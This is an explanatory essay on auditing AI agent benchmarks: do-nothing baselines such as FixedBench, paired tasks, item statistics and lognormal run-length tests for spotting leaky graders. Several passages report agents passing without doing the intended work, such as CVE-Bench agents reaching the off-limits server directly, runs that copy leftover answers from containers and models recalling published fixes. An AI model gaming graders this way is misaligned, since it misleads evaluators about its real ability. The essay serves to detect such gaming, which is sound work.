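Some tasks that a do-nothing run passes are worth keeping, because doing nothing is the right response. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built FixedBench, a benchmark on which a do-nothing agent would score 100%. They took 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and applied the accepted fix before the agent started, so each report was out of date and the agent should have left the working code alone. This situation is common in practice, and the paper cites an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

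Five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, so the benchmark measures something that agents find difficult, and it can show that one agent is better at it than another. An agent that does nothing on one of these tasks should pass based on the final code, but the pass isn't evidence that the agent investigated the bug.

That reading is mostly fair for at least one agent. The researchers used a second model to label what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. The agent explicitly recognised that the bug was already fixed in 90.8% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, compared with 25.7% of the runs where it made unnecessary changes. The remaining 9.2% of correct runs may include some where the agent simply gave up. They probably also include labelling errors, since the second model found only 75% of the behaviours that human reviewers had marked. But this result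 covers only one capable model, and a weak agent that stopped because it was confused would get the same credit for every task it abandoned.

FixedBench counts an agent as having done nothing if it changes only tests, comments or documentation. Of the correct runs, 69.2% added a test for the issue, so a strict comparison with the original files would have failed most of them.

### Grading a refusal fairly

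One remedy is to require evidence that the agent checked the relevant fact. This works best when that fact is in only one place. In the τ-bench refund task, an agent can't reliably know that the ticket is non-refundable without looking up the booking, so the grader could require that lookup. The usual objection to grading particular steps is that it punishes valid alternatives, but that objection is weak here. However, an agent that looks up every booking and then refuses every request would still pass.

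Requiring the agent to perform a particular check works badly when there are several ways to check. In the correct FixedBench runs, the agent looked at the code's version history 63.8% of the time and tried to reproduce the bug before editing 49.2% of the time. Requiring a look at the history would therefore fail more than a third of these runs, and requiring an attempt to reproduce the bug would fail about half. The agent also did each check in about 30% of the runs where it went on to make unnecessary changes, so neither check guarantees good judgement.

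Another remedy is to pair each task that calls for inaction with a similar one that calls for action. For example, the customer with a non-refundable ticket can be paired with one who makes the same request but has a refundable ticket. An agent that always refuses or always agrees passes only one task in each pair, so it scores zero if credit requires passing both. An agent that can issue refunds but decides by tossing a coin passes a quarter of the pairs.

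The choice of twin makes a large difference, as results from Gloaguen and colleagues show. They tried telling agents to reproduce the bug first, and to report it and change nothing if it was no longer present. This instruction raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini correctly left fixed code alone from 60.5% to 88.5%. On the original versions of the tasks, with the bug still there, its success rate was 65.5% with the instruction and 60.8% without it. Judged by this pair of versions, the agent had become better at recognising when to act.

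The researchers also prepared closer twins, 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the code, so it still needed work. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left this code alone in 77.3% of cases and solved only 5.3% of the tasks. With the instruction, those figures were 93.6% and 2.9%. These tasks are harder than average because the weaker model had already failed them, but that doesn't explain why the same agent made fewer changes after receiving the instruction. At least part of its improvement on the fixed code came from stopping more often, whether or not the code was fixed. A twin with a partial fix can therefore catch an agent that checks carelessly, as well as one that never acts, which a twin with an obvious bug would also catch.

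Good twins take work to write, and a failure on the active twin can be hard to interpret, because the agent might have recognised that a refund was due and then made a mistake in issuing it. Pairing is still the best of these remedies if a benchmark is meant to measure judgement about when to act, because the agent can reach its decision in any way.

The cheapest remedy is to publish the do-nothing score as a floor. Anyone who had seen 38% next to the GPT-4o agent's 35% would have known to be careful with the airline results. It is tempting to go further and correct each score for the floor, as examiners sometimes do for guessing on multiple-choice tests. With a score s and a floor f, the usual formula is

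corrected score = (s − f) / (1 − f).

For the GPT-4o agent this gives (0.35 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about −5%, which is not a sensible measure of its ability. The formula assumes that every agent automatically gets the floor points, but an active agent can lose them by making a change it should not have made.

Reporting two scores avoids this problem. The do-nothing run already divides the tasks into those it passes and those it fails. After repairing any task where inaction passes but shouldn't, the developer only has to total each group separately. A do-nothing agent then scores 100% on the tasks that call for restraint and 0% on the rest. No such breakdown is available for the GPT-4o agent. Its 35% could have come from many different mixtures of good refusals and completed bookings, and a customer choosing an agent would want to know which.

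## What does it mean when a small model passes a task meant to be hard?

Unlike an agent that does nothing, a small model might do the intended work. If it passes a task labeled "hard", the grader may be leaky, the label may be wrong, or the model may have managed the task. By Bayes' rule, the odds depend on how often that model passes sound tasks of the same difficulty. Benchmark developers rarely know that rate, so they usually start by looking for results that seem out of place.

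Item T.10 of the checklist by Zhu and colleagues recommends comparing agents' results on easy and difficult tasks in pilot runs. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible. If agents succeed only on difficult tasks, there may be a shortcut. An agent with the skill for difficult tasks should manage most of the easy ones too, so one that passes only the difficult tasks probably didn't use that skill. The difficulty labels could also be wrong, which is worth checking first because it takes less time.

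Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, because agents consistently passed one category of attack in trial runs. In that category, the agent had to make the application contact a server that was off limits, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server. The agents could reach it directly over the internal network, without attacking the application. After Zhu and colleagues closed this route, the agents' success rates fell by 10%.

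Zhu and colleagues list this case under another checklist item, which calls for an automatic reference solver. But a reference solver would have passed despite the bug, so the useful evidence was that a whole category looked too easy.

A category that every agent passes is easy to notice without statistics, but odd patterns are harder to see in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and mixed results. Developers of educational tests have the same problem with exam questions, and several groups have borrowed their methods.

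### Item-rest correlation

Test developers call each question or task an item. To calculate an item-rest correlation, give each agent a 1 if it passes the task and a 0 if it fails, and then find its score on all the other tasks. The item-rest correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between these two numbers across agents:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here x is an agent's result on the task, s is its score on the other tasks, and a bar marks an average. Including the task in s would noticeably raise the correlation in a small benchmark.

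Suppose six agents score 10, 20, 30, 60, 70 and 80 on the other tasks. The table shows four patterns of results on one more task.

| Agents that pass | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 80 | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three weakest | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | −0.95 |
| Only the three strongest | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | +0.95 |
| All six | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | undefined |
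| The weakest and the three strongest | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | +0.54 |

In the top row, the average score is 45 and the average result is 0.5. The numerator is −75 and the denominator is √(1.5 × 4,150), or 78.9, which gives −0.95. If all six agents pass, every x equals the average, so the formula divides zero by zero.

All four tasks could be leaky. If only the weakest agents pass, the grader may be rejecting the right answer and accepting a common mistake. If only the strongest pass, they may have found an exposed answer that the others missed. If everyone passes, the leak may be available to every agent, as in CVE-Bench. In the bottom row, a small model may have found a leak by accident while the strong agents solved the task as intended. A maintainer who reviewed only tasks with negative correlations would check the top row and miss any leaks in the other three.

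The bottom row shows a small model passing a hard task, yet the task's item-rest correlation of +0.54 looks healthy. This correlation measures how closely results on the task track results on the other tasks across all agents, so one surprising pass can have little effect on it. Finding such a pass requires looking at the individual result.

Six agents are also too few for a negative correlation to mean much. If three of them pass a task for reasons unrelated to ability, all 20 possible sets of three are equally likely, and four of those sets give a correlation of about −0.44 or lower. An easy task can also have a negative correlation. If every agent passes except the strongest, which happens to crash, the correlation is −0.60.

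Truong and colleagues explicitly assume that one underlying ability determines each agent's chance of passing, and that more ability always helps. Agents that do well on one task will then tend to do well on the others, so the true correlation between a task and the rest can't be negative. This makes a negative value suspicious when it is measured across enough agents. But if the benchmark tests several distinct skills, a sound task could have a negative correlation because it needs a skill that the otherwise strong agents lack.

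They also found a question on which models scored better by misunderstanding the prompt. It came from AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse or avoid harmful content. The prompt, written in heavy Australian slang, asked for a graphic-novel character who was a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, in the technology business. It tested whether the model would produce a negative stereotype. Models that didn't know the slang and wrote about actual birds got better scores.

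### A floor under the pass rate

Item response models predict each agent's chance of passing each task. The Rasch model described earlier uses only the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. A fuller version is

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which controls how sharply the pass rate rises with ability. The lower asymptote, c, is the pass rate that remains when ability is very low. As θ falls, the exponential term grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and only c is left.

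On a multiple-choice question with four options, c should be about 0.25, the rate for random guessing. On an agent task with no easy guess, it should be close to zero. On a hard task with a = 1 and b = 2, a weak agent with θ = −2 passes 1.8% of the time if c is zero and 61% of the time if c is 0.6. For a strong agent with θ = 2, the same change raises the pass rate only from 50% to 80%. When c is high, even the weakest agents often pass, however hard the intended work is.

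The Rasch model has no guessing parameter c, so it can only treat a leaky task as an easy one. A model with c can represent a task that is hard to do but easy to pass, provided that strong agents pass it more often than weak ones. If every agent passes every time, that model can't distinguish a leaky task from a very easy one either.

Estimating c takes many agents because only weak ones provide much information about it. In the best case, the weak agents are independent and so far below the task's difficulty that they pass only at the floor rate. With one run from each of n such agents, the standard error of the estimate is √(c(1 − c)/n). If the true value is 0.6, estimating it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 92 weak agents. If only a third of the available agents are weak enough, it takes nearly 280 agents in total.

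Triage doesn't need that much precision. If c is 0.6, the chance that five weak agents all fail is only 1%, so running five will nearly always produce at least one suspicious pass. A smaller leak is harder to notice. If c is 0.1, all five fail 59% of the time, and it takes 29 agents to have a 95% chance of at least one pass. The real chances of noticing a leak are lower than these figures, since small models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

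For most benchmark maintainers, then, a simple count of passes by weak agents is more practical than a fitted c. But a fitted model also gives an expected pass rate for each agent on each task, so a maintainer can list the passes with the lowest expected rates and read those trajectories first. This would pick out the weak agent's pass in the bottom row of the table, which the correlation did not reveal.

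### How often flagged questions turn out to be bad

Four recent studies test item statistics on real benchmarks, and three of them measure how well the statistics find bad items. All four used question-answer benchmarks, where a model gives one reply and takes no actions.

Truong and colleagues used results from 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks. They ranked the questions by their average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions, a measure related to item-rest correlation. Tetrachoric correlation treats each right or wrong answer as a cut-off on a continuous scale and estimates how closely the scales of two questions are related. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had clear flaws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared several statistics against an earlier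 review that had found 88 invalid questions out of 997. They found these questions sooner with their statistics than with simple measures of disagreement between models, but no statistic let them find all 88.

Land and Bikel tested 114 models on 20,986 items, some factual questions and some choices between competing answers. They used a four-parameter statistical model, which adds an upper limit, d, on the pass rate of very strong models. Their statistic measures whether an item's results fit better with d set to 0 or to 1, and so whether stronger models move away from the published answer or towards it. GPT-5.4 judged the published answer wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items, after reading other models' arguments for both sides.

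Ranking the same items by low item-rest correlation gave 88% for the top 200. Both methods reached 98% for the top 100, so the simple correlation works about as well for a short review but falls behind as the list gets longer. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because a strong model judged the items and the statistics mostly pick up disagreement between strong models and the answer key. When Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models, the figure for the top 100 stayed at 98%, but they acknowledge that the remaining models could share its biases.

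More elaborate statistics may not help much. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, proposed one that measures how well a rising curve of any shape can predict the results on one question from those on another, averaged over all pairs. They scored each statistic by its AUC, here the chance that a random bad question ranks as more suspicious than a random good one. The new statistic was clearly better than item-rest correlation on high-school mathematics (0.91 against 0.79), but about equal on GSM8K (0.87 for both) and on a selection from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (0.86 against 0.87).

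Some of the labels in this comparison came from the review by Truong and colleagues. Nobody had systematically reviewed the MMLU selection before, and their experts checked questions in it that a correlation had already flagged. A bad question that no correlation flagged would probably count as good, which biases the comparison in favour of statistics of this kind.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked questions by c and by more than 100 other measures, using random subsets of 50 models and 200 questions. c did badly, with an average rank of about 95, compared with 13 for their own statistic and 51 for a version of item-rest correlation, perhaps partly because 50 models are too few to estimate it. The bad questions in the test were mainly ones that were ambiguous, had wrong answer keys or had graders that rejected correct answers. These faults don't necessarily raise the weakest models' pass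 rate, so the result is only weak evidence against using c to find leaks.

The fourth study, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), calculated item-rest correlations for 66 older models on 567 MMLU questions and 72 newer models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, and its pass rate generally rose from the weakest models to the strongest. Two others had correlations near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on them. Even MMLU-Pro, which experts had reviewed, had some questions with poor correlations. The study did not check how many of the suspicious questions were faulty, so it gives no precision figure. The correlations were fairly stable when the researchers resampled a larger pool of 122 models or left out all the models from one developer.

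Most of the faults in these studies take credit away from good answers, so 84% and 95% should not be read as the chance that a flagged agent task is leaky. GSM8K's grader, for example, accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, and in 93% of those the fault was in the grading. Such faults produce negative correlations because strong models lose points they deserve. A leak instead lets agents score points they didn't earn, and strong agents often still pass as before.

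They did find one pattern closer to a leak. In some MMLU subjects, "all of the above" was usually correct whenever it was an option, and many models favoured it, which gave them unusually high scores on some of the harder questions. If both weak and strong models choose that option, the correlation will be near zero or undefined rather than strongly negative, so to catch this a maintainer would have to look for hard questions with high pass rates.

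### Fewer agents and noisier runs

Researchers have also fitted item response models to agent benchmarks, but mostly for other purposes. Ge and colleagues used a one-parameter model to predict difficulty, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a two-parameter model to study how well SWE-bench separates the leading agents. Neither study tested whether the statistics could find leaky tasks, and their models omit the guessing parameter, c.

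Agents are expensive to run, so usually few are tested. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. According to Ge and colleagues, running one agent through SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so following that advice would cost $21,000 to $40,000. Small models should be cheaper, but item statistics also require results from strong agents for comparison.

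When Land and Bikel used fewer models, the share of wrong answers among their 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Even 71% is good, since wrong answers were rare overall. But those 100 items were the most extreme of about 19,000. In an agent benchmark with 500 tasks, the top 100 would be a fifth of the benchmark, and if 50 of the tasks were leaky, even a perfect ranking could reach only 50%. A benchmark of that size needs a much shorter review list.

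SWE-bench Verified has results for each task from 134 submissions. The two-parameter model could use only 468 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because all the submissions had the same result on the other 32. The weakest submission solved just two tasks, so at least 30 of those 32 were never solved, and at most two tasks had a leak that let every submission pass. A single very weak agent can thus rule out universal leaks on nearly a whole benchmark, though its failures are less informative if it had trouble submitting anything.

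Repeated results from similar agents can differ a good deal. Liu and colleagues found five cases in which developers submitted the same model and harness more than once, on different dates. The scores within each case differed by 13 to 116 tasks. Some of the difference is probably due to changes in the harness rather than chance, but either way, a maintainer with one old result for an agent can easily misjudge how weak it is.

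Averaging repeated runs reduces noise but can also hide evidence of a leak. Ge and colleagues counted a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task as passed if the agent succeeded in at least half of its attempts. This rule is reasonable for estimating difficulty, and they reached similar conclusions when they used every attempt. But it is a poor choice for finding leaks, because a weak agent that passes two runs out of five counts as failing, and those two trajectories may be the ones most worth reading.

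Weak agents also normally pass some tasks that slightly stronger agents fail. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of agents of similar strength and measured the percentage of the weaker agent's passes that the stronger one shared. The median was 93.5% for agents that solved at least 370 tasks, but only 71.2% for those that solved between 100 and 199. At that lower median, an agent that solved 150 tasks would have about 43 passes that a slightly stronger agent lacked. By the estimate cited earlier, agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 26 tasks, without a correct patch. Even if all 26 were among the 43, leaks of that kind would not explain the other 17.

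Ge and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the shortage of agents. They model an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and one for the harness. Leaderboards for different benchmarks share few complete agents but many models and harnesses, so separating the two lets researchers combine results across leaderboards. This can improve the estimate of how weak an agent is, and so of how surprising its pass is, but it doesn't add runs on the suspicious task.

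### Does the statistic depend on which agents are compared?

Liu and colleagues write that "Discrimination is a property of an item against a population." On SWE-bench Verified, the ten best agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so for those agents the item-rest correlation is undefined on 336 of the 500 tasks. But across all 134 submissions, the same 336 tasks discriminated better on average than the other 164 (mean discrimination of 2.52 versus 1.82). They separated older agents from newer ones very well but could not separate the newer ones from each other.

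Leaving out weak agents can also remove the evidence of a leak. In the bottom row of the table, dropping the agent that scored 10 raises the correlation from +0.54 to +0.95, which makes the task look excellent. If a benchmark is tested only on the latest large models, there can be no surprising pass by a small one. A few cheap, weak agents are therefore worth including in every pilot, even if their scores are of no other interest.

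A small model isn't always a weak agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on SWE-bench Verified with nine harnesses and solves between 168 and 317 tasks. The harness may not explain the whole gap, since different teams built and tuned these agents. But the range is wide enough that "small" should refer to the agent's results on other tasks in the same harness, not to its model's parameter count.

### Specialised skills, answer habits and memory

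A weak agent may also pass a hard task because it is good at that kind of task. The one- and two-parameter models exclude this possibility, because they assume that an agent with higher ability has a better chance on every task. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers overall, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. A coding agent could similarly do poorly overall and still be good at database queries.

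If a special skill explains the pass, the agent should also do well on other tasks that need that skill. Hardy and colleagues suggest calculating the statistics within each topic when a benchmark covers several, which makes this pattern easier to see. In agent benchmarks, however, a topic may contain only five or ten tasks, too few for a reliable comparison.

Some models seem to specialise in certain questions only because they favour certain answers. Luo, Jiang and colleagues found two versions of one model that did about equally well on questions about humorous edits to names. One version did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. The item-level data study found a similar pattern in a set of 1,000 simple deduction questions, where the results grouped largely by which animal was the correct answer. Neither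 pattern is much evidence of reasoning skill. An agent that always tries the same fix could likewise pass a few hard tasks where that fix works.

Weak models can pass sound questions that strong models fail. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had checked carefully. The weaker models seemed to be guessing, so they were right about a quarter of the time, while many stronger models chose the same plausible wrong option. Someone looking only at the results couldn't tell this from a wrong answer key.

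A small model may also pass a hard task because it has memorised the material. Land and Bikel found a suspicious case in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a small model that scores other models' answers. When the published answer to an item in a preference benchmark appeared to be wrong, the model agreed with it 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The items may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

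An agent could similarly pass a SWE-bench task by recalling the published fix. The patch might be correct, so the problem would be task validity, and a stricter grader would not help. A small model with different training data may still fail the task, which is one reason to try several small models before rewriting the grader.

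## When is a passing run too short to be believed?

A passing run is suspicious if it is too short to contain the work the task requires, however strong the agent is. Pass rates show which tasks look too easy but not how much work the agents did, so a maintainer has to check the trajectories. This requires a measure of length and an estimate of how long honest work on the task would take.

### Steps, tokens, time and cost

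The table compares four common measures of length.

| Measure | What it counts | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Actions, or exchanges between the model and the harness | Batched commands, empty calls, different definitions of a step |
| Output tokens | The pieces of text that the model writes | Wordiness, hidden reasoning, reasoning settings |
| Wall-clock time | Minutes from the start of the run to the end | Slow servers, retries, downloads, shared machines |
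| Cost | The bill for the run | Prices, discounts, text that the model rereads |

Steps are the easiest to count, but researchers define them differently. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) counts a thought, an action and its result as three steps. Bouzenia and Pradel, whose scheme the paper adapted, count all three as one iteration, so the same run could have 60 steps in one study and 20 in another.

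The harness can also change the number of steps without changing the amount of work. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built a simple harness and used it to collect about 154,000 trajectories. They gave Claude models a target, such as "make 50+ tool calls", to encourage them to check the environment instead of reasoning at length. With the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the target. A harness that lets the model send several commands at once can reduce the number of steps. With Claude models, this moved effort from the steps to the reasoning between them, so a run could look shorter without taking less work.

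A run's output token count includes the model's reasoning only if the harness records it. Some providers charge for reasoning but don't show it. If the harness counts only visible text, a model that reasons for 30,000 tokens and then writes a 500-token script looks as if it had the answer from the start. The provider's usage figures are therefore a better source for this count than the saved trajectory.

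Token counts that include input grow faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads the conversation at every step. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes one run with 8 steps and 88,207 tokens and another with 100 steps and 2,620,266 tokens. The longer run had 12.5 times as many steps but about 30 times as many tokens, and rereading presumably explains most of the difference. Cost has the same problem and also depends on prices.

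Wall-clock time is usually the noisiest measure. On Terminal-Bench 2, Gupta and colleagues found that slow model servers, retries and several tasks sharing one machine all used up the time limit. But time is useful when part of the work has a minimum duration. In Bercovich's task, installing Windows XP in an emulator took at least 30 minutes, and a more skilful agent can't make the installer run much faster. A pass after five minutes would need an explanation, such as a copy of the installed system left in the container.

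For most tasks, output tokens are the best of these measures, if the count includes hidden reasoning and the runs being compared use the same harness and reasoning setting.

### What an honest run contains

A small fix can take an honest agent many steps. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes a task from SWE-bench Verified whose solution changes one line. An agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps to solve it. It browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and then ran several checks. An agent built on GPT-4 took almost as many steps (36) on the same task, but produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

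A small number of edits is not a reason to suspect a passing run on this benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its fix in a single edit in 70% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 77%. On Deep-SWE, a benchmark that requires much larger repairs, agents usually built the fix over many edits. Successful runs typically came close to a known correct fix only about three-quarters of the way through or later.

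A run without checks is not very suspicious either, because some agents rarely check their work. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured the share of steps each agent spent on validation, such as running tests. It ranged from 39.3% for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.1% for one built on Doubao, a ByteDance model. The two agents solved 79% and 78% of the tasks, respectively.

An honest run consists mostly of reading the code and checking the work. An agent can skip the checking, but skipping the reading is much harder unless it remembers the code from training.

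### Why successful runs can be both shorter and longer

Several studies have found that agents take longer when they fail. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared three coding agents and found that failed runs were longer and varied more in length. This may be because a struggling agent keeps trying things. A short pass might therefore just be a sign of a good run.

Mehtiyev and Assunção tested the pattern on a much larger set of 9,374 runs, in which 19 agents attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the result reversed. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 (63%) of those tasks.

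Both results can be true because length depends on the task and on the agent. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks and failed more of them, so its failures were longer on average. On any one task, stronger agents were more likely to succeed and generally took more steps.

This can happen even if passing has no direct connection with length. Suppose a careful agent takes 30 steps on every easy task and 60 on every hard one, while a hasty agent takes 20 and 40. There are 100 tasks of each kind. The careful agent passes 90 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and the hasty agent passes 70 and 10.

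| Runs compared | Average steps when passing | Average steps when failing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, all tasks | 40.7 | 55.0 |
| Hasty agent, all tasks | 22.5 | 35.0 |
| Both agents, easy tasks | 25.6 | 22.5 |
| Both agents, hard tasks | 56.7 | 47.1 |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its passing runs, but among tasks of the same difficulty, the passing runs are longer. Neither comparison holds both the agent and the task fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção could not make a comparison that did, because they had only one run by each agent on each task. They conclude that length alone should not be used as a signal of failure.

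Using a single cut-off to look for leaks has the same problem. If the maintainer in this example flags every pass under 25 steps, they will flag only the hasty agent's 70 passes on easy tasks. If the careful agent uses a leak to pass a hard task in 30 steps, half its usual number, the cut-off will miss that pass even though it deserves attention.

On Terminal-Bench 3, passing a hard task tends to take more output tokens than passing a tractable one. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues took 346 tasks that an ordinary agent had passed honestly at least once, and found the fewest output tokens used in any honest pass on each. The median was 24,829 tokens for the 217 hard tasks and 12,388 for the 129 tractable ones. If one task is picked at random from each group, the shortest honest pass on the hard task uses more tokens 75% of the time (AUC 0.750, 95% confidence interval 0.700 to 0.801).

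If the logarithms of these token counts are normally distributed with the same spread for tractable and hard tasks, a cut-off at 12,388 tokens would flag half of the tractable tasks and about 17% of the hard ones. About 64% of the flagged tasks would be tractable, although tractable tasks make up 37% of the total. All of these passes count as legitimate because the auditors had excluded tasks with suspect graders.

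The gap between the medians also overstates how much extra work a hard task takes. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues sorted the tasks by pass rate, so tractable tasks had more passes, and the shortest pass tends to be shorter when there are more of them. Terminal-Bench 3 had about 33 ordinary runs per task, which gives about 20 passes at a 60% pass rate and three at 10%. Even if passes on both tasks had the same distribution of lengths, with a spread of 0.5 on the log scale, the shortest of three would typically be about 1.7 times as long as the shortest of 20. The observed ratio was 2.0. Using each task's median pass length instead of its minimum would avoid this problem and be safer for finding leaks, because a single leaking run can set the minimum.

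### A test that allows for the task and the agent

Exam researchers have a similar problem when they look for people who saw the questions in advance. Such people may answer quickly, but so may fast readers, and some questions take everyone only a few seconds. A useful check has to account for how fast the person usually answers and how long the question usually takes.

Van der Linden (2006), in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, gave each person a speed, and each question a time intensity and a discriminating power. He fitted the model to response times from the adaptive version of a test in the US military's Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. It fitted very well, whereas a model with normally distributed times could not reproduce their skew. Run lengths are likely to be skewed too, because a run can last five times as long as usual but can't be shorter than zero.

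The model works with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. If t is the length of a run, b is the task's demand and s is the agent's speed, the expected value of ln t is b − s. The actual values vary around it with a standard deviation of 1/a, where a is the task's precision. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Random Guessing Behaviors* gives this as a normal distribution for the logarithm of the time, with mean b − s and variance 1/a² in the notation used here. Subtracting the mean from ln t and dividing by the standard deviation gives

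z = a[ln t − (b − s)].

A value of −2 means the run was two standard deviations shorter than expected on the log scale. For agents, t can be the number of output tokens, in which case a "fast" agent is one that uses few tokens.

Suppose a typical agent uses 60,000 tokens to pass a task, and a particular agent usually needs two-thirds as many as the others. Its expected length is 40,000 tokens. The spread is 0.5, so a = 2, and about two-thirds of its honest passes should use between 24,000 and 66,000 tokens. If the agent passes with only 6,000 tokens, then

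z = 2 × (ln 6,000 − ln 40,000) = 2 × (8.70 − 10.60) ≈ −3.8.

If the model is right, an honest pass this short happens about once in 13,500 runs. The probability that this run was honest also depends on how common leaks are and how often leaking runs are this short.

A benchmark with many runs will produce some low token counts by chance. The next table shows how many flags to expect among 10,000 honest passes. The last column assumes that passes using a leak typically take 6,000 tokens instead of 40,000, with the same spread.

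| Flag passes with z below | Length on this task | Flags in 10,000 honest passes | Share of leaking passes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14,700 tokens | 228 | 96% |
| −3 | 8,900 tokens | 13 | 79% |
| −3.8 | 6,000 tokens | 0.7 | 50% |

If 100 further passes used the leak, a cut-off of −3 would produce about 79 correct flags and 13 false ones, few enough to read. A cut-off of −2 would catch 17 more leaking passes but add more than 200 false flags. A benchmark with only 500 passes could use −2, since there would be about 11 false flags by chance.

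These numbers depend heavily on the spread. If the true spread is 0.8 instead of 0.5, about 89 of the 10,000 honest passes will fall below the strictest cut-off, instead of fewer than one. A maintainer with only a few runs per task can't estimate a separate spread for each task very well, but could pool the runs and estimate one spread for all tasks. Van der Linden's results suggest this is reasonable, because giving all questions the same precision made the fit only slightly worse. This still needs checking for agent tasks, but pooling is probably safer than relying on a spread estimated from five runs.

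The expected length should be estimated from passing runs, because failed runs don't show how long success takes. They can be long because the agent got stuck or short because it gave up. The agent's speed should be estimated from its other tasks. Otherwise, a short pass would make the agent look faster, which would make the length of that pass look more normal.

The model also assumes that an agent's speed is the same on every task. This is doubtful for an agent that works quickly on database queries and slowly on web pages. Estimating speed separately for each kind of task would help if the benchmark is large enough.

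### When the leak sets the expected length

If every run uses the leak, the expected length already reflects it. In the example, passes would then typically take 6,000 tokens, so a 6,000-token run would have a z near zero and look normal.

The test gets weaker when a maintainer calculates the mean and spread from passes on the same task and some of those passes used the leak. If one pass in ten used it, the z for a 6,000-token run rises from −3.8 to about −2.3, because the short runs lower the mean and widen the spread. If half of them used it, z is only about −0.9. A median and a spread pooled from other tasks would be more reliable when a minority of runs used the leak, but nothing calculated from the same runs will help when they all did.

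The expected length then has to come from elsewhere. A person can estimate how long the task takes, and the maintainer can use the other tasks to convert human minutes into tokens. The maintainer can also run the agent in a copy of the environment without the exposed answer, which works well for a suspected leak but requires already knowing what to remove.

Exam researchers also need clean data for comparison. In *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016) simulated an exam in which some people knew some of the questions beforehand. They marked these people's answers to the known questions as correct and then looked for changes in each question's statistics. The most sensitive signs were a fall in discrimination compared with earlier versions of the test and a rise in local dependence, meaning that answers to different questions agreed more than ability alone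 would explain.

When 10% of the people knew 11 of the 80 questions, combining these signs with the change in difficulty detected all 11 compromised questions (a sensitivity of 1.0) and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other 69, or three or four questions (a specificity of 0.95). At the same rates, this method would flag about 35 tasks in a benchmark of 500 with ten leaky tasks, including all ten.

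These rates come from answer patterns, not response times, so they do not show how well z would work. The simulation also made detection easier, because advance knowledge always produced a correct answer and the researchers had a clean version for comparison. An agent that finds an exposed answer may ignore it or copy it wrongly.

### Checking what the agent read

A simpler test, which needs no statistics, is for the maintainer to list the files or records that any solver must read and flag every pass in which the agent never opened them. In the shop task, the number of overdue orders depends on the database, so an agent that writes "23" into count.txt without querying the orders table has guessed the number or found it somewhere else.

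The agent's speed, reasoning setting and number of steps don't affect this test. It works even if every agent uses the leak, because the list comes from the task and not from other runs. It can also catch a false pass in a long run, such as one where the agent spends 50 steps exploring the container, finds a leftover answer and never touches the database.

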